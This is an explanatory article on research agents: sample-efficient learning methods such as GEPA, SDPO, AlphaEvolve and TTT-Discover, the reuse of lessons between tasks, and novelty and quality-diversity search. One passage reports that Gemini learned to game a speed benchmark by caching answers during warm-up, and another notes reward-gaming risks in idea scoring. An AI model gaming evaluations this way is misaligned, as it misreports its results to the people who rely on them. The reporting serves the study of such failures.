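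Rejecting null controls is still not enough to make a result trustworthy. The paper also tested the usual way of labelling features inside a language model, which looks for words that often accompany a feature. This method rejected all 16 null controls, but when the researchers removed a labelled feature's contribution from the model, predictions of the matching word got worse as expected for only 45% of the features. The figure for comparable features with other labels was 0.5%, so the labels did carry real information. Some of the failures may be due to the removal test, which did not work reliably on the larger of the two models.

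A null control for autoresearch is easy to calculate. If no change had any effect, every score would be a random draw, and the loop would keep a change whenever its score set a new record. Records become less likely as the run goes on, so 100 worthless changes would produce about 4 apparent improvements and 700 would produce about 6. Zhao and colleagues' agents kept at least 22 changes in 100 experiments, and Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700. Luck alone is unlikely to explain either result, though it could account for several of Karpathy's 20. The faster training of the 24-layer model is better evidence that the changes worked as a group, because it came from new runs on a model that was not used to choose them.

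## How can a language-model agent learn from a handful of trials?

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of experiments needed by choosing them well. An agent can also reduce it by learning more from each experiment, especially if it uses the error messages and logs as well as the final score. Methods that do this have matched ordinary reinforcement learning with a quarter of the attempts or fewer. That can still mean many trials, since the methods below used anywhere from 30 to more than 25,000. Lessons carried from one project to the next have helped some models and hurt others.

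### How much can one trial teach?

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If an attempt passes with probability *p*, its result carries on average

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. That is one bit when *p* is a half, but only 0.08 bits when *p* is 1% and 0.01 bits when it is 0.1%. Failing again on a problem that an agent almost always fails tells it very little.

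Suppose one of a program's 100 lines contains a bug. Finding the line takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, so even perfectly chosen pass-or-fail tests would need seven results. An error message with the line number provides all of that information at once. It may also include the cause, such as division by zero, and the input that triggered it.

A numerical score can carry more than one bit, but it doesn't show which part of a change was responsible for the result. A long record can also contain little information, as when a log repeats the same line a million times. Feedback helps only a learner that can interpret it, so all these methods rely on what the language model already knows.

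### Rewriting the instructions

GEPA leaves a model's weights alone and improves its prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

1. Run a prompt on a few training questions and keep the full record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning, any error messages and the score.
2. Have a language model read the records, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
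3. Run the new prompt on the same questions, and discard it if it does no better.
4. Otherwise, score it on a separate validation set and add it to a pool of prompts.
5. Pick a prompt from the pool to improve next.

GEPA chooses which prompt to improve next from those that score best on at least one validation question. It drops any prompt that another dominates, then chooses among the rest in proportion to how many questions each leads on. If two prompts remain, one leading on 12 questions and the other on 4, the second is chosen a quarter of the time. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always improving the prompt with the best average.

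The lessons can be specific. One search system's prompt included this rule: if the first result gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, search for the region next.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using the open model Qwen3-8B. GRPO raised the average score from 45.2 to 48.9 using 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA raised it from 45.2 to 54.9 using between 1,839 and 7,051. GEPA used most of its attempts to compare prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find the best ones.

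GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38.0 against GEPA's 32.0, perhaps because written advice helps less with a skill that takes practice. Agrawal and colleagues note that GRPO studies use up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. The comparison therefore shows that GEPA learns faster from a few thousand attempts, but not that GRPO would score lower after a longer run. GEPA needs fewer attempts and should save computation too, although the model must process a longer prompt on every use.

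### Putting the feedback into the weights

SDPO, the method that agents failed to match in InnovationEval, uses feedback to change the weights. In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), one model plays both student and teacher. The student answers a question and receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct attempt from the same group. The teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its input. It doesn't write a new answer, but recalculates how likely each token of the student's answer is in the light of the feedback. Each possible token gets the weight

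log [π(token | question, feedback, answer so far) / π(token | question, answer so far)].

In one example, the student has to list the numbers from 1 to *n* and writes "range(1, n + 1)". The feedback is "Don't include n". If the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 0.8 to 0.1 (invented figures), "+ 1" gets a weight of −2.1, while tokens the feedback doesn't affect get weights near zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same weight.

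On 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B went from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO, which reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. The model was trained and evaluated on the same problems, though it saw results from only half of the tests during training. The scores don't show how well it would do on new problems. When Hübotter and colleagues gave each answer a single averaged weight, SDPO still beat GRPO, so the written feedback helped even without token-by-token weights. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SDPO did worse than GRPO, presumably because a model that small can't make good use of feedback.

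Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model on one hard problem at a time. GRPO learns nothing until an attempt passes, but SDPO can learn from the error messages of failed attempts. On nine problems that the model almost never solved, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Independent attempts succeeded in 41.5% of runs, and a long conversation that included feedback on the model's earlier attempts succeeded in 35.6%. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22% chance of success. The sample is small and excludes problems that none of the three methods could solve.

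SDPO needs fewer attempts and less computation. Its extra step adds little computation because the teacher only processes an answer that has already been generated. On chemistry questions, one model trained with SDPO took 50 minutes to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in five hours.

### Evolving programs

When the aim is a better program, a system can keep the programs themselves. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, stores programs with their scores. At each turn, it gives a language model one program to improve and several others to draw on. The model proposes edits, and an evaluator runs the edited program and adds it to the store.

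Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, whereas the earlier FunSearch used millions. The difference is partly due to stronger language models. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

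AlphaEvolve can also save computation by running cheap tests first. Suppose a full test takes an hour, and a one-minute test can rule out 90% of programs. Testing 1,000 programs then takes about 117 hours instead of 1,000. As with successive halving, the short test may reject a program that would have done well in the full one.

Thousands of tests are still too many if each one trains a model. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, use three mechanisms to reduce the number. The first chooses which program to edit, giving each a weight of

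*s* / (1 + number of earlier edits),

where *s* rises from 0 to 1 with the program's score and is 0.5 for the median program. A top program that the system has already edited nine times gets a weight of at most 0.1, so an untouched median program is at least five times as likely to get the next turn. The second mechanism compares each new program with the stored ones before testing it, and rejects near-copies. The third records which of several language models produce the largest improvements, and uses those models more often.

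Lange and colleagues tested the system on fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. With 150 tests, it reached 2.635982, against 2.635862 for AlphaEvolve's published solution. The gain is less than 0.005%, and the researchers did not run AlphaEvolve with the same budget.

Another test was closer to a real research project. The system had 30 trials to improve a loss function that spreads work evenly across the parts of a language model, and each trial trained a small model on about 2 billion tokens. The resulting loss function also beat the standard one on a model about five times as large. On programming contests, however, the system raised scores by only about 2.3% and often stayed close to the program it started from.

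ShinkaEvolve runs fewer experiments but makes more calls to language models. Newer systems try to reduce both. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that learns which programs to test in full. It matched the baseline's performance with 59% to 82% fewer full tests and 61% to 89% fewer tokens. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) takes its feedback directly from code changes and the evaluator, without using a model to summarise earlier attempts.

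A simple setup is sometimes enough. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new circle-packing records for $28, using one model call per turn and no store of programs. Testing programs in parallel can make their scores unreliable. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), programs competed for the same hardware during the search, and their ranking changed several times when the researchers tested them again.

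### Training on a single open problem

Like the last SDPO experiment, TTT-Discover trains a model on a single problem, but it uses a numerical score instead of written feedback. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) argue that a discovery lies outside the training distribution by definition, so attempts at the problem itself are the most valuable data. At each of 50 steps, an open model from OpenAI makes 512 attempts, 64 from each of eight starting points. The method favours starting points that have led to the highest scores and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.

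Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with reward *R* the weight

*w* = exp(β*R*) / (average of exp(β*R*) over attempts from the same starting point),

and makes attempts with a weight above 1 more likely, apart from a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose four attempts score 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and β is 20. The third is above average, so ordinary reinforcement learning would encourage it. Here its weight is only 0.47, and training encourages only the best attempt, which has a weight of 3.47.

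The baseline was the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model. The first three rows of the table are mathematical bounds, and the last two are running times of GPU programs:

| Problem | Better if | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
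| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 GPU | lower | 1,371 μs | 5,390 μs | 1,161 μs |
| MLA-Decode on an MI300X GPU | lower | 1,654 μs | 2,286 μs | 1,669 μs |

TTT-Discover beat independent sampling on all five problems and set a new record on three. On the minimum overlap problem, sampling alone also beat the old record and achieved over a third of the total improvement. On TriMul, sampling alone produced a program almost four times slower than the best human one, so training made a much bigger difference there.

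A run costs about $500 but uses 25,600 attempts, far more than a handful. If run one after another, five-minute attempts would take three months, and week-long experiments would take about 490 years. The method gets more from a given number of attempts than sampling does, but training adds computation. It therefore suits problems with a fast automatic test.

An agent may not need to change its weights to learn, since much of what it would learn from weight updates can apparently be stored outside them. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) keeps the weights fixed and improves an external memory instead. This method beat weight updates on five tasks with three models. On three of these tasks, it passed TTT-Discover's final score within 25 steps, and with Qwen3-8B it used 83% to 85% less computation over a full run.

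But a growing record may no longer fit in the model's input. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests, long conversations reached this limit after roughly a thousand attempts. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) addresses this by training the model that chooses hypotheses on the tree of experiments it has already run. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the training by updating only a small model that advises a large, fixed one, with 3,840 attempts per run.

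The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Keeps from a trial | Changes | Trials | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Attempt records and written feedback | Prompt | 1,839–7,051 per task | Attempts, probably computation |
| SDPO | Feedback or a correct attempt | Weights | A quarter of GRPO's | Both |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs and scores | Store of programs | Thousands | Experiments; computation through early tests |
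| ShinkaEvolve | Programs, scores and notes | Store and choice of models | 30–150 | Experiments |
| TTT-Discover | Solutions and scores | Weights and store | 25,600 | Attempts, compared with sampling |

The trial counts aren't directly comparable, since answering a question may take seconds while training a model takes hours. When experiments are slow, ShinkaEvolve's extra model calls take little time by comparison, and avoiding even a few near-copies is worthwhile.

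### Can an agent imagine its experiments?

Model-based reinforcement learning replaces most real trials with imagined ones. EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues published in 2021, learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each and beat the human baseline on average. It works in a cycle:

1. Play the game and record the screens, actions and rewards.
2. Train a network to turn each screen into a compact description, and to predict the next description and reward after any action.
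3. Before each real move, use the network to search through possible sequences of moves, and choose the most promising one.
4. Compare the predictions with what happens, and retrain the network.

If the program simulates 50 moves before each real one, it simulates five million over 100,000 real moves. Dreamer, another system, trains its strategy entirely on sequences that its network generates. Both methods need fewer real interactions but more computation.

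A research project is much harder to imagine than an Atari game. Two hours of play provide about 100,000 moves to learn from, while a project may have a few dozen experiments. The screen shows most of what matters in a game, but an experiment's result can depend on a bug, an impurity or a detail that nobody recorded. Errors also accumulate over a sequence of imagined steps, as they do in a long chain of reasoning.

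A model is least able to predict the results of the most interesting experiments. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) expect existing language models to judge new algorithms poorly, because the best ones would be unlike anything in the models' training data. They propose an "algorithm world model" that learns from many pairs of algorithms and results. A search that relies on an existing language model's predictions will also tend to pick the ideas whose results the model overestimates most.

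An agent could still use the predictions to choose which experiments to run first, as long as it bases its conclusions on real results. This would save some experiments even if the model were often wrong. A program can also replace the network where the rules are simple, as in Zeng and colleagues' harness for ARC-AGI-3, but this is harder with noisy training runs.

### Practising on generated research tasks

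Meta-learning gives an agent many different problems to make it better at learning. Goldie and colleagues built a task generator called DiscoGen and a fixed set of test tasks called DiscoBench. In one task, the agent has to write the loss function and network for a reinforcement learning program while the rest of the code stays fixed. It can test its ideas in two environments, but its score comes from two others that it never sees.

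For a field with *m* editable parts, *d* data sets and *b* versions of the code, the number of tasks is

6*b*(2ᵐ − 1)(3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1).

The first bracket counts the choices of parts to edit. The second counts the ways to assign the data sets to practice, the final test or neither, with at least one for practice and one for the test. The 6 is three possible goals times two starting points. Language modelling, with *m* = 3, *d* = 4 and *b* = 2, has 4,200 tasks. There are about 99 billion tasks in total, but 98% of them belong to one field, reinforcement learning with several agents. Many tasks differ only in their combination of data sets, so the total is a poor measure of variety.

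Goldie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise another agent's prompt 30 times, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. They then compared the prompts by Elo rating, a scale from chess on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons:

| Practice tasks | Familiar fields, hidden data | New fields, hidden data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
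| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

More varied practice clearly helped in familiar fields. In new fields, the 41-point gain would mean winning about 56% of comparisons, and the confidence intervals for 1 and 30 tasks overlap. The steady rise is weak evidence that some of the benefit carries over to new fields. Scores on the data that agents could see would have been misleading, because in familiar fields the prompt from five tasks scored best on that data but did much less well on hidden data.

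Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports that Roberta Raileanu, one of the researchers, sees meta-learning as a way to improve the process of discovery and not just one solution. So far, Goldie and colleagues have tested it only by changing a prompt. The three open models in their main evaluation scored below the standard code, which the models could have written themselves. Stronger agents might gain more or less from the same practice.

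Meta-learning requires many experiments in advance, so it is worthwhile only if later projects need fewer. Goldie and colleagues have not shown that they do, because they measured the quality of the results, not the number of experiments needed to reach a given quality.

### When old lessons mislead

Li and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from their own experience. They stopped runs on 32 AutoResearchEval tasks near the midpoint and continued each one in two ways. One agent kept its memory (the conversation, notes and code comments), while the other got the same program without it. For six of the seven models, the next version scored 0.036 to 0.145 higher on average with memory, on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.013 lower with memory, mainly because a few unfinished programs scored zero.

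Experience from a different task helped less reliably. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one task in each category, then used those lessons on 19 other tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 and GPT-5.5's by 0.063. Claude Opus 4.7's hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017.

DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about checking constraints, testing changes and restoring a working version. Without them, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. Raising those 13 scores to 0.41 each would account for the whole gain from the lessons, so the lessons may have done more to prevent failed runs than to improve DeepSeek's ideas.

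More specific lessons could mislead. Opus had learned that storing earlier results for reuse makes a program faster, and spent six rounds trying this on a task where most inputs occurred only once. This is concept shift, because the technique's effect on speed had changed. The lesson was true of the first task, but it left out the condition that inputs must repeat.

Gemini's lessons included a trick for deceiving the evaluator. On a task to speed up a hash function, Gemini's code computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed run. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, although the function was no faster. Gemini's best scores rose by an average of 0.003 across all 19 tasks, but they would have fallen by about 0.03 without this false gain.

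A lesson can also be wrong from the start, for instance if it rests on one unlucky result. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes missed better solutions because they drew conclusions too early or stuck to an earlier approach. Hübotter and colleagues saw a similar effect in long conversations, where the model did better when it saw the feedback on its earlier attempts but not the attempts themselves.

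How agents record their experience also matters. All three models that Li and colleagues tested did better with a short list of lessons than with access to the whole earlier project. Two models also did better with their own lessons than with each other's. GEPA's prompts transferred between models more easily. Prompts written for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But these prompts were reused on the same kind of task, while Li and colleagues' lessons were applied to a new one.

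Reusing experience can save experiments by helping an agent avoid approaches already known to fail, but a bad lesson wastes them. Agents could reduce this risk by recording the conditions and evidence for each conclusion. If Opus had noted that storing results helped because most inputs repeated, it could have counted the repeats in the new task before trying the idea for six rounds.

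## How can a search be steered towards unfamiliar directions?

A search can reach unfamiliar solutions if it rewards difference as well as performance, or if it keeps the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall. In simulated mazes, ignoring the goal has worked far better than heading straight for it. This approach is harder to apply to research, because a program can measure how far an idea is from known work much more easily than whether it is good. Several methods make a model's ideas more varied, but researchers have tested only a few dozen of those ideas in experiments.

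### Why can a search miss its goal by heading straight for it?

Autoresearch keeps only changes that bring an immediate improvement. This rule fails when the route to the best program passes through programs that score worse. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley call useful intermediate results stepping stones. One of their examples is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you have to push your fingers together, which at first seems to make things worse.

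Some stepping stones come from work on a different problem. In the talk that Air Street Press reports, Raileanu pointed out that nobody could have invented the computer by improving the abacus. The computer required the vacuum tube, which engineers had developed to amplify radio signals.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the neural networks that steered the robots, and bred from the networks whose robots ended closest to the goal. In the harder of two mazes, some dead ends came close to the goal, while the route to it first led through places much farther away. The algorithm solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and choosing the parents at random solved it in 4. When the algorithm instead rewarded robots for ending somewhere new, it solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

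### Novelty search

The method that solved the maze is called novelty search:

1. Choose a way to describe behaviour. In the maze, this was the robot's final position.
2. Test each new candidate and compute its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours, among both the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones:

 novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

 where μ₁ to μₖ are those *k* nearest behaviours.
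3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Breed the next generation from the most novel candidates.
5. Stop when a candidate happens to reach the goal.

With *k* = 3, a robot that ends 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2, and one that ends 10, 20 and 30 units away has a novelty of 20. The hundredth robot to end in the same dead end therefore has almost no novelty, however close it is to the goal. Later robots have to get better at avoiding walls to end up anywhere new.

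Novelty search's advantage over goal-directed search depends on how misleading the score is. In the easier maze, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, though novelty search needed a third as many attempts. On the hardest maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), goal-directed search failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from a prediction based on earlier generations, succeeded in 67.

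Novelty search also needs limits on what a candidate can do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 for the ordinary method. Robots could now always reach somewhere new by driving away from the maze, which taught them nothing about it. A search over training programs could fail in the same way, since there are countless untried programs that nobody has had a reason to try.

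Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When the description recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, the search solved the original maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places could look identical. Recording up to 200 positions along the route did not make the search worse. An autoresearch agent that described its programs only by their scores would have the same problem, since two programs with equal scores may work in different ways.

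### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search rewards performance again, but only among similar solutions. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a widely used version called MAP-Elites:

1. Choose a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight.
2. Divide the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
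3. Test some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random, change its solution slightly and test the result.
5. Put the new solution in its own cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse one. Otherwise discard it, and return to step 4.

A slow, heavy robot stays in the grid as long as no other robot of its height and weight is faster. It can then serve as a stepping stone, because a later change may turn it into a light robot that is faster than any other in its new cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together found better solutions for each cell than searching each one separately.

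In autoresearch, the features might be the small model's size and its memory use. The grid would keep an unusual program while the agent worked on it, whereas the ordinary loop would discard it after one poor run. According to *MadEvolve* (2026), quality-diversity search has become a core part of AlphaEvolve and similar systems. But somebody still has to choose the features, and a search spread evenly over model sizes may use the same familiar optimiser in every cell.

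### Do research agents benefit from exploring more widely?

In their September 2026 study of creativity in autoresearch, Zhao and colleagues also measured how widely each of the six models explored in its 100 experiments. Between 84% and 96% of a model's ideas differed from every change it had already tried, but only 22% to 48% changed a variable, or a combination of variables, that it had not changed before. Most of the new ideas were therefore new values for variables the model had already adjusted.

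Proposals that involved new variables made up 37.0% of all proposals but produced 62.8% of the total improvement, almost three times as much per proposal as the rest. Models that tried more new variables tended to improve the program more (*r* = 0.788, *p* = 0.063).

This does not establish that exploring more widely causes better results. With six models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.07 to 0.98, and Zhao and colleagues tested four such correlations, which made it more likely that one would look strong by chance. A more capable model might both think of more variables and write better code. Timing may also explain part of the 62.8%. Every variable is new the first time an agent changes it, and most of the models increasingly returned to old variables later in the run, when the easiest improvements had probably already been made. Separating these explanations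 would require making the same model explore more in some runs than in others, which Zhao and colleagues say they did not do. Their results also come from a single task.

GPT-5.5 seems to have explored narrowly. It had the largest share of successful changes (28%) but the smallest share of new variables (22%). In 64 of its 100 experiments it changed the same variables as in the previous one, once for 13 experiments in a row. A high success rate can therefore mean that an agent is making small, safe changes.

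*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) comes closer to testing cause, because it changes how the agents work. Eight agents working independently on one research task settled into five groups of similar ideas, which the paper calls idea basins, and stayed there even when the software periodically condensed their conversations. The paper's remedy is to branch and clear the conversation at intervals while keeping the accumulated work. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this improved performance and made the agents explore more widely. Clearing the conversation may also help in other ways, so wider exploration may not explain the whole gain.

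Simply giving agents time to explore seems to be less effective. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents could not start writing their paper for 48 hours unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. They still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

### Coherent ideas that researchers are unlikely to have

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, treat the quality of an idea and its unfamiliarity as separate things to measure. They want ideas whose parts fit together but which no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. Their method, first published in March, has five steps:

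1. A language model breaks 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method. A program groups similar statements into 273 "idea atoms".
2. A small model learns which atoms occur together in papers. A combination's coherence is the average log-probability that this model gives to its atoms.
3. A second model learns which atoms suit which authors, by matching some of an author's atoms to the rest of that author's work. A combination's availability is the median match among the authors who fit it best. The median prevents one researcher who works on everything from making every combination look available.
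4. The program converts coherence and unavailability into standard deviations from the average, *z*_C and *z*_U, and ranks combinations of three atoms by (1 − β)*z*_C + β*z*_U.
5. A language model writes up each selected combination as a research idea.

Suppose one combination is very coherent but ordinary (*z*_C = 2, *z*_U = 0) and another is less coherent but unusual (*z*_C = 1, *z*_U = 1.5). With β = 0, the ordinary one scores 2 and the unusual one scores 1. With β = 0.7, the value Artiles and colleagues used to generate ideas, the unusual one scores higher, at 1.35 compared with 0.6.

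To test the scores, they rebuilt both models from papers published before 2025, ranked all 1.14 million possible combinations, and counted how many of the 2,424 combinations in 2025 papers were in the top 10,000. Ranking by coherence alone put 762 there, 36 times as many as expected by chance, but only 29 of these had not appeared in earlier papers. With β = 0.4, the top 10,000 included fewer 2025 combinations (453) but more new ones (40). About 12 new ones would be expected by chance.

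Pushing the search harder towards unfamiliar ideas made the predictions worse. At β = 0.6 the list contained 31 of the 2025 combinations, compared with 21 expected by chance, and at β = 0.9 it contained none. The test therefore gives more support to a moderate preference for unavailable ideas than to the setting of 0.7. Artiles and colleagues reply that unavailable ideas may take longer than a year to appear, which is reasonable but makes the method hard to refute quickly.

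They also compared their ideas with those from language models that chose atoms from the same list, and with random combinations. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up all the ideas. The second column below estimates how many distinct ideas each set of 300 amounts to. The last two columns cover ten ideas per method, first as people rated the proposals and then as a model judge ranked the reports after an agent had run experiments (1 is best, 0 is worst):

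| Who chose the atoms | Distinct ideas | Rating of proposals | Rank of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artiles and colleagues' method | 225 | 4.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 4.03 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 3.68 | 0.50 |
| Random choice | 250 | 3.75 | 0.30 |

Claude produced 198 distinct ideas when it chose all 300 combinations in one conversation and could see its earlier choices, so much of the gap in variety comes from asking for each combination separately. Before the experiments, people rated the random ideas slightly above Gemini's, perhaps because a good writer can make any three methods seem to belong together. The random ideas came last by a wide margin after the experiments, so ratings of untested ideas can mislead. The method's lead over Claude is small for a comparison of ten ideas each, and two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research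 directions.

Some of Claude's ideas drifted towards more familiar topics during the experiments. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the subject of two of its ten proposals but eight of its ten final reports. None of the reports from Artiles and colleagues' method drifted this way. An agent may therefore need steering while it develops an idea as well as when it chooses one.

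### Borrowing methods from distant fields

Changing only the prompt takes fewer resources. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) have a model list the objects in a research problem and the relations between them, then find a problem with similar relations in another field. A second request asks the model to use this analogy to look for a method in that field.

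One of the problems Shen and colleagues worked on was predicting the properties of oligonucleotides, short strands of DNA or RNA used as drugs. The effect of a short pattern depends on where it occurs in the strand, much as the value of a chess piece depends on its square. Chess programs store these values in tables and blend one table for the opening with another for the endgame. They adapted this method by blending values for the ends of a strand with values for its centre.

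They compared three kinds of prompt on 50 biomedical problems. The table shows the share of solutions that a model judge rated as novel:

| Model | Asked for a solution | Asked for one from another field | Asked for an analogy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

People also found the analogy-based solution more novel than the one from a plain request for another field in 78% of comparisons, and they judged 67% of the analogy-based solutions to be reasonable approaches.

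Shen and colleagues then had a coding agent implement one promising solution for each of four problems, and all four worked. The chess method improved on a simple linear model for most of the six data sets, and a version with extra features set records on two. A method from economics greatly improved predictions of how much cells vary in their response to a treatment, while the accuracy of the average prediction stayed about the same. A signal-to-noise test from telecommunications beat 14 published methods on one measure of communication between cells. The fourth solution, a method for studying brain signals, mostly agreed with the existing method and performed about as well.

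Shen and colleagues chose the four solutions for their promise and did not implement ideas from ordinary prompts for comparison. Their results show that some distant analogies lead to useful methods, but not whether they do so more often than a model's first suggestion.

Other systems search the literature for ideas to combine. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a team of agents modelled on a real paper's authors searched for related work and revised each other's ideas. The ideas were more varied than those of earlier systems, and their rated quality fell between that of rejected and accepted conference papers.

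### Training a model to have better ideas

In *DeepInnovator*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead. They collected 1,012 recent papers and gave a 14-billion-parameter model a summary of the earlier work that each paper cited. The model proposed an idea, received comments from a second model and revised the idea several times. A third model, which could see the idea in the real paper, scored each version. The reward for each revision was the rise in the score.

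Keeping the comments separate from the scores makes it harder for the model to earn a reward by repeating a critic's phrases, but other tricks remain possible. An idea's length affected its score, so Fan and colleagues had to penalise ideas outside a fixed range of lengths. If the scores were consistent, the rewards would add up to the last score minus the first, so a model could earn more by starting with a poor idea.

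Models and experts compared the trained model's ideas with those of other models, but nobody carried out any of the ideas. Model judges preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its starting model in 81% of comparisons for novelty and 88% for feasibility. Against each of six larger models, its ideas won at most 23% of the feasibility comparisons. Experts in law, education and biotechnology, which were outside the training data, judged its ideas more novel than GPT-4o's 54% to 62% of the time, with 13 to 15 judgments per field. The education experts never judged its ideas more feasible than GPT-4o's.

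A more basic limitation is that the reward compares the model's idea with one that researchers had, so it trains the model to predict the ideas people would have. That may be very useful, but an excellent idea that nobody would have thought of could score badly.

### Who decides what is worth exploring?

It is easy to reward a search for finding ideas unlike known work, but most such ideas are useless. One response is to ask a language model which of them are interesting. *OMNI* (2023) did this to choose tasks for a learning agent. Nobody has a formula for what makes a task interesting, but a model trained on human text has learned some of what people find interesting. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has the model compare each new task with similar ones in an archive, and discards the new task if it adds nothing.

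Such a judge can probably reject a task that differs from an old one only in its colours. But it learned what is interesting from human writing, so it is likely to favour directions that people already find interesting. The model judges seem to have had this problem when they preferred GPT-5.5's questions to questions that experts found less obvious. Raileanu presents a model judge as a stopgap for the same purpose. Even a perfect judge of present usefulness would reject a stepping stone whose use becomes clear only later.

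Artiles and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating unfamiliarity from publication records instead of a model's judgement. However, most failed attempts go unpublished, so a combination may be missing from the literature because nobody thought of it, or because several people tried it and gave up. An experiment is needed to tell which, so it is safer to use a model judge only to rule out ideas that are incoherent or untestable, and then test the rest experimentally.

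### How many trials does breadth cost?

Novelty search needed about 35,000 attempts on average to solve the harder maze. Running that many five-minute experiments one after another would take four months, and week-long experiments would take about 670 years. Quality-diversity search can need even more attempts. An early use of MAP-Elites took 20 million tests to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk.

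A surrogate model, as in Bayesian optimisation, can greatly reduce the number of evaluations a search needs. In *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017) searched for low-drag wing shapes across a grid with 577 usable cells. They fitted a Gaussian process to the shapes they had simulated, ran MAP-Elites on its predictions, simulated a varied set of the most promising shapes and repeated. With 1,000 simulations, fewer than two per cell, they found better shapes than ordinary MAP-Elites did with 100,000. In nearly half the cells, the shape they found performed within 5% of the best known. But each shape had only ten adjustable settings, few enough for a surrogate to work well.

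A search that explores broadly on a very small budget can do little to refine each solution. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) used MAP-Elites with only 30 candidates per run, which typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so at most half of the candidates could have competed with an earlier solution in the same cell. Spreading candidates across cells still prevented the system from spending its whole budget on versions of one design.

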